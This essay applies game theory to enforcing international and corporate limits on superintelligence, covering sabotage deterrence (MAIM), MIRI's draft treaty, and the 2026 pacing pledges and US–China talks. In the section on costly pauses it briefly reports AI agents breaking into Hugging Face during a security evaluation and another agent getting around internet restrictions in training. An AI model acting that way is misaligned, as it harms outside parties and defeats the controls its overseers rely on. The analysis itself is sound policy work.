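In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a treaty would hold without force behind it. They expect sabotage to deter states instead. If one state tried to dominate through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, first by covertly interfering with training and then, if necessary, by physically attacking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they propose measures that include a clear escalation ladder and greater transparency about AI projects.

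The punishment has to come early because there may be no chance to impose it later. Tan compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which the victim of a first strike can still retaliate. Under the payoffs from his earlier example, a nuclear attacker with an 80% chance of success would lose 2 by attacking and another 100 if it failed. Attacking would be worthwhile only if victory were worth more than 27.5, or more than 52.5 if failure meant losing 200. In his AGI race the corresponding figure stays at 2.5 however bad a catastrophe would be, because waiting offers no protection and nobody can retaliate against the winner. Sabotage is meant to restore deterrence by punishing a state before it finishes its project.

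Whether it can do so depends on how much the saboteur loses by carrying out the sabotage. Suppose, for illustration, that disabling State B's project is worth 30 to State A if B is breaking out of a limit, and 5 if B is complying, since it still weakens a competitor.

| Cost to A of sabotage | If B complies | If B breaks out | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A sabotages | A sabotages | B gains no protection by complying |
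| 15 | A holds back | A sabotages | B has a reason to comply |
| 60 | A holds back | A holds back | B can ignore the threat |

Sabotage is a useful sanction only in the middle row of the table, and critics of MAIM have mostly placed it in the bottom row. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal soon after it appeared, in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls their main objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. More limited attacks might damage a project without stopping it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI progress rather than halt it. They add that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would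 remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states already routinely spy on one another and prepare for sabotage. They regard disabling a project that threatens a state's survival as self-defence rather than aggression. This makes covert sabotage more believable than Rehman and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't show that states would use it only against violators.

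#### Root's model of mutual sabotage

The first model in Root's RAND paper is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other in equilibrium. The competition gets worse if Root adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, or "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce.

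This is a serious problem for MAIM, because the threat of punishment cannot deter a state that will be punished whether or not it complies. If each state damages the other's projects whatever their purpose, neither can avoid damage by showing restraint. Covert sabotage is especially likely to have this effect. Karl Mueller's contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection edited at RAND (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects: defence, the threat of retaliation and reassurance. Retaliation is hard to threaten when the victim cannot prove who was responsible, so a covert saboteur may face few consequences.

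Root finds that risks which build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible. In the table, this could happen if sabotage put something valuable at risk. For example, A might need B's help to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and lose that help, worth 10, if it sabotaged a compliant B. A's loss from sabotaging a compliant B would then rise from 2 to 12, and A would hold back. If A also lost the help by sabotaging a B that was breaking out, it would still do so, since 30 is more than 12.

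#### Seeing the violation in time

All of this assumes that A knows what B is doing. If A puts the chance that B is breaking out at *q*, sabotage is worth 5 + 25*q* to A. If A loses 15 by attacking, it attacks once *q* passes 40%, when B is still probably complying. If A would lose 155 from a breakout instead of 30, it attacks once *q* passes about 7%. Each state will therefore attack on weaker evidence the more decisive it expects superintelligence to be.

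Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence depends on an unmistakable red line, since everyone would know that a nuclear attack had happened. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line, a credible threat and a response that does real harm to the violator, and finds that MAIM does not yet meet these conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM assumes. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other's work with near-paranoia and that a misreading could start a war.

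A compute cap would supply the red line that MAIM lacks, and inspections would give both states better evidence than espionage alone. In the calculation above, inspectors who lowered A's suspicion from 50% to 30% would prevent an attack. Sabotage is therefore weaker as a substitute for an agreement, as MAIM proposes, than as a last resort within one.

Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one state absolute superiority. If he is right, sabotage is worth less than 30 in most cases and states have less reason to attack on weak evidence. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to pre-empt each other's progress, and that they disperse, hide and harden their AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise recommend resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk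 and Promoting Stability*, and explicitly do not seek to restrict the pace of AI. Both strategies could make war less likely, but they would not enforce a limit, and hidden data centres would make one harder to verify.

### Enforcement in the draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement combines inspections with an explicit right to use force. Scher and colleagues set out three stages:

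- **Clarification.** A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled the procedure, allows ten.
- **Inspection and penalties.** The Executive Council can order an inspection, to which the accused state must grant access within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.
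- **Protective Actions.** With credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any member can carry out cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy data centres. Outside emergencies it must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions and visa bans.

An accusation could therefore lead to an inspection within about a week. But the inspection would need the consent of every member of the Council, which would begin with only the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself or reject individual inspectors. Scher and colleagues also propose separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts and asylum for whistleblowers, which would partly compensate for this. A refusal would raise suspicion, but the accuser would then have to decide whether to attack without the evidence an inspection could have supplied.

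The draft also keeps AI chips so that people can continue using current systems. Scher and colleagues concede that this could shorten the time needed for a breakout. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more, giving members much longer to respond with measures milder than force. Scher and colleagues judge the benefits of continued use to be worth the risk.

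A state's incentive to punish depends on what it believes about superintelligence. A government that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone gains by stopping it, even if the effort brings heavy losses. Scher and colleagues write the threat into their draft treaty to deter states that wrongly consider the technology beneficial. They also ask members not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action or treat it as an act of aggression.

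That promise is likely to fail in the case it was made for. A state that decided to build superintelligence would have shown that it did not share the fear behind the treaty, and it would probably see an attack on its data centres as an attack on its territory. The clause might do more to restrain third states, which could otherwise join the violator's side. The Council would also review each action afterwards and could penalise a member that had used the treaty as a pretext, unless that member sat on the Council.

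Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These attacks show that powerful states will sometimes use force against a weapons programme, though neither target had nuclear weapons.

The agreement's rules on withdrawal are stricter than the NPT's. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after it left. If the other parties could make it comply, a departing state would lose the means of a quick breakout, whereas North Korea could leave the NPT and keep what it had built.

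### Small defectors and nuclear-armed great powers

A small state that broke an AI limit would probably depend on others for its chips, and the draft agreement bars members from selling chips to outsiders. The state would have no seat on the Council, so it could not block an inspection there. If the United States and China agreed to act, it could do little to retaliate.

Getting the two to agree would be the difficult part. Pakistan escaped punishment when the United States needed its help, and North Korea gained Russia's protection on the Security Council when Russia needed ammunition. A small state developing AI could win similar protection if a great power wanted its models or data centres. That power might also place a prohibited project there to avoid responsibility.

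Sanctions on small states can also be too light. A government that could be attacked whether or not it complied would be in the top row of the sabotage table. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its government in 2011. North Korean officials have cited this as a reason to keep their weapons. Members of an AI limit would need to promise safety to states that complied, and to keep that promise even during other disputes with them.

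China or the United States could retaliate in kind, since the other would also have data centres to protect. Each could also block action by the UN Security Council. A chip embargo would do little harm to the United States, and it would harm China less each year as China's own production grew. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of war might be enough to enforce a limit, but it could also make a state reluctant to punish a small breach of a compute cap, or anything else short of an obvious breakout.

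James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep critical systems off networks, and the attacker could not test its plan in realistic conditions. A violator could therefore still retaliate against an attack on its data centres, which makes force a less credible sanction. The state that fell behind would also keep its deterrent, so it would have less reason to fear a breakout and could rely on slower penalties, such as trade restrictions or resuming its own programme.

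Fearon's argument concerns domination by a rival, and nuclear weapons do not protect against a system that escapes its owner's control. The argument also reassures only governments that accept it. Mueller warns that leaders will act on what they believe AGI can do, and a leader who expected a rival to disarm his country within months might strike even if the rival was incapable of disarming it.

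## The pacing commitments of 2026: what firms and governments reveal about the game

Companies and governments can only guess whether their rivals prefer restraint to racing, but in 2026 they gained some evidence. Several AI companies offered to slow down or to accept outside checks, and some paused work unilaterally. The American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI risks but not to limit development.

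### What the companies offered

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the dangers of its models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy implies that Anthropic prefers P to S when rivals are close, since it would rather keep developing than stop alone. This fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, because the policy does not specify whether Anthropic would stop if its rivals did.

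An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. Employees cannot commit their companies to a slower pace, so the letter is better evidence of opinion within the industry than of any company's payoffs.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the essay and pledged to match that commitment. Hosting evaluators reduces a company's lead only slightly, whereas slowing down alone could reduce it a lot. Both men therefore committed to evaluators first and left the pace of development to a later agreement.

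A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If every company has enough reason of its own to hold back a dangerous model, they are in a harmony game and don't need an agreement. That condition is plausible for faults that would embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits, but less plausible for a catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

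### Whether an offer to slow down carries information

A player in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma might offer to slow down if others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, the player would want its rival to believe the offer because it gains most by racing while the rival holds back.

In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann argued that such talk may be uninformative even in an assurance game. In his example, two players each get 9 if both cooperate and 7 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who promises to cooperate gains if the other cooperates, whether the player means to keep the promise (9 rather than 0) or break it (8 rather than 7). Either kind of player would therefore make the promise, so the other player learns nothing from hearing it.

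The argument applies whenever T is above P, meaning that a racer does better if its rival holds back. This is true in both RAND's model and Gan's.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, replied by distinguishing two properties of a promise. A promise is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed does best by keeping it. Aumann's promise is self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin accepted that his argument had force but suspected that talk would still help people cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint has neither property.

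Experiments partly support them. Gary Charness (2000) found that messages helped players cooperate when senders wrote them before choosing an action, but helped much less when senders had already chosen. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton (2001) found that agreements were more fragile in games with Aumann's structure than in games where players had no reason to mislead each other.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, 2004) offers the most encouraging result for AI. In its model, each side is unsure whether the other would always prefer to arm. Under some conditions, an arms race is certain if the two sides cannot talk, but talk can bring its likelihood close to zero. The result requires that there be little chance of facing a rival that would always prefer to arm. Talk can therefore help rivals who already think they are probably in an assurance game,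 but it does little to convince those who suspect a prisoner's dilemma.

### Pauses that cost something

Andrew Kydd (2000) argued that states can show they are trustworthy through concessions that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by making. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival would keep to a mutual slowdown. A promise that trustworthy and untrustworthy rivals would both make leaves that estimate at 50%. But if a trustworthy rival would pause on its own 60% of the time and an untrustworthy one 20% of the time, seeing the rival pause raises the estimate to 75%.

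Several such pauses took place in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then paused more work on its most capable models and, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

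These actions are stronger evidence than the September pledges, but on a narrower question. A company whose agents have just attacked outsiders has its own reasons to stop, whatever its rivals do. Suppose it loses 1 unit for each week it pauses, and pausing prevents further incidents that would lose it 3 units. A two-week pause is worthwhile, but a three-month pause would lose it 13 units. The company's willingness to stop briefly shows that it takes some dangers seriously, but not that it would accept a long slowdown, or keep to one if a rival seemed about to overtake it.

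Amodei and Altman later wrote that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said the slowdown had caused real competitive harm, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Rivals cannot easily check these statements, so they are what game theorists call cheap talk, even though an actual slowdown would put a company at a disadvantage. Evaluators inside the companies could make the statements more credible if they were free to report how much training had taken place.

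### Why companies are easier to restrain than states

A government can use law to change the game among companies. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with T at 4, R at 3, P at 2 and S at 1, an expected fine of more than 1 for racing makes restraint the better choice for each company, whatever the others do. The companies do not need to trust one another, and the government can impose the fine without joining the race. No authority has comparable power over the United States and China.

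This may be why some companies have asked for regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September. Amodei's later essay proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. A company that would cheat on a voluntary slowdown might sincerely prefer an enforced one, because its payoff is 3 when everyone must show restraint and 2 when everyone races. It might also want rules that burden its competitors more than itself. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, expressed a similar suspicion, saying that powerful figures with vested interests should not set the pace of AI.

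The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it has no legal force. Anthropic and Meta both signed it even though their leaders disagree about the need for a slowdown, so their signatures are weak evidence of how either would respond to a demanding limit.

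The government's reluctance comes partly from the game among states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the Trump administration is among the critics of regulation who cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. An American speed limit would solve the companies' problem at home but leave Chinese developers free to continue. A government that preferred both countries racing (P) to restraining only its own developers (S) would refuse to impose a limit until it expected China to do the same.

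Not everyone in Washington accepts this reasoning. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported in November. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

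Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping first agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in May, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two sides held a first exchange during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a Washington summit that ended on 25 September, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

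An incident channel is mostly a coordination problem, because neither the US nor China wants to mistake an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who said that if AI agents accessed sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. The governments have to settle what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need a domestic system requiring its major companies to report serious incidents. What each government can promise the other therefore depends on its ability to enforce reporting at home.

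Reporting also creates some temptation to cheat, because an honest report may reveal a secret capability or an embarrassing failure. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to Chinese state television, said the rules should specify which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report them. The two governments have not announced any such penalty.

Progress after September was slow. Before the presidents' third summit of the year, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the summit included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to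 keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. But in early December, The Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

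On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the American government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The restrictions may slow Chinese AI, but they apply whether or not China accepts a limit, so they give it no reason to accept one unless the United States offers to relax them in return.

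### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, or clear signs in China's public words and actions that it wants to get there first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-linked actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies the story supports. Zuckerberg, for example, wrote in August of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

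American statements are more openly competitive. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States has raced consistently either, since it repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. The November restrictions weaken that part of their case.

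Rendall and colleagues' argument bears directly on the dispute between RAND and Tan, who assumed that each side should take the other's acceleration as given. If China has not begun to race, the United States can still influence its choice. They warn that American racing could provoke China into joining, in which case China would be behaving like a player in an assurance game.

China's purchases of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, are suggestive evidence for this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent's explanation that Chinese orders had been few because the country was building its own chip supply. A government in a short sprint to superintelligence would probably buy every chip it could, but one preparing for a longer contest might accept slower progress now to avoid depending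 on its rival.

China may also be holding back because it lacks computing power, in which case its restraint would end when its supply improved. An executive at the Chinese developer Zhipu expects Chinese models to break through within 24 months and perhaps overtake foreign ones, according to etnet's *智譜(02513):中國大模型相對美國機會更多，於未來兩年突圍* (2026). His forecast shows that some Chinese companies intend to compete at the frontier, although he has a commercial reason for optimism and selling better models is a different aim from racing to superintelligence.

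Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States share its safety research, as it shared with the Soviet Union technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think this would signal cooperative intentions. Aumann's argument suggests that the signal would be weak. No state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so a state that intended to race would also have reason to share. Sharing could still make both countries safer, and it would be a stronger signal if the state gave up commercial or military value by sharing the research.

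### Deadlock over one limit and agreement over another

Some governments may prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which would put them in deadlock. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI almost completely good. Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, rejected the calls for a slowdown, saying "Development is paramount".

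Statements like these are in one way more informative than promises to cooperate, because a state in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game wants its rival to hold back, and announcing that it will race makes that less likely. But a leader may be addressing voters or bargaining for better terms, and in a game of chicken a state might announce that it will race in the hope that its rival gives way. Trump's position is also unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report from the same week in which he said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations.

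If both governments are in deadlock, they have no agreement to enforce. If only one is, it would need a payment or a penalty to accept a limit.

The same government can be in deadlock over a broad limit and willing to accept a narrow one. Gao opposed slowing AI as a whole but said restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is close to Amodei's concern about recursive self-improvement. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. A narrow limit might therefore be easier to accept than a general slowdown but harder to define and inspect.

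### Monitoring, sanctions and membership

The commitments of 2026 contain more provision for monitoring companies than for monitoring states, and none has a formal penalty.

| Commitment | Monitoring | Sanction | Members and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | The company's own risk reports | None from outside | Anthropic, which need not pause without a significant lead |
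| The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies' own accounts | None | Each company alone |
| The evaluator pledges | Outside evaluators inside the companies | None announced | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The White House accord | An external auditor and a board committee | None in law | Six companies that chose to sign |
| The US–China dialogue and incident channel | Notification by the governments | None announced | The United States and China |
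| The understanding on military AI | None announced | None announced | The United States and China |

None of the 2026 pacing commitments has a minimum participation clause like the Montreal Protocol's. With such a clause, each company could turn its conditional offer into a firmer commitment to slow down, which would take effect only once named rivals had also signed. In an assurance game, the clause and reliable evaluators might be enough to sustain the slowdown. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company could sign and then race in secret, so the signatories would still need a government to punish it.
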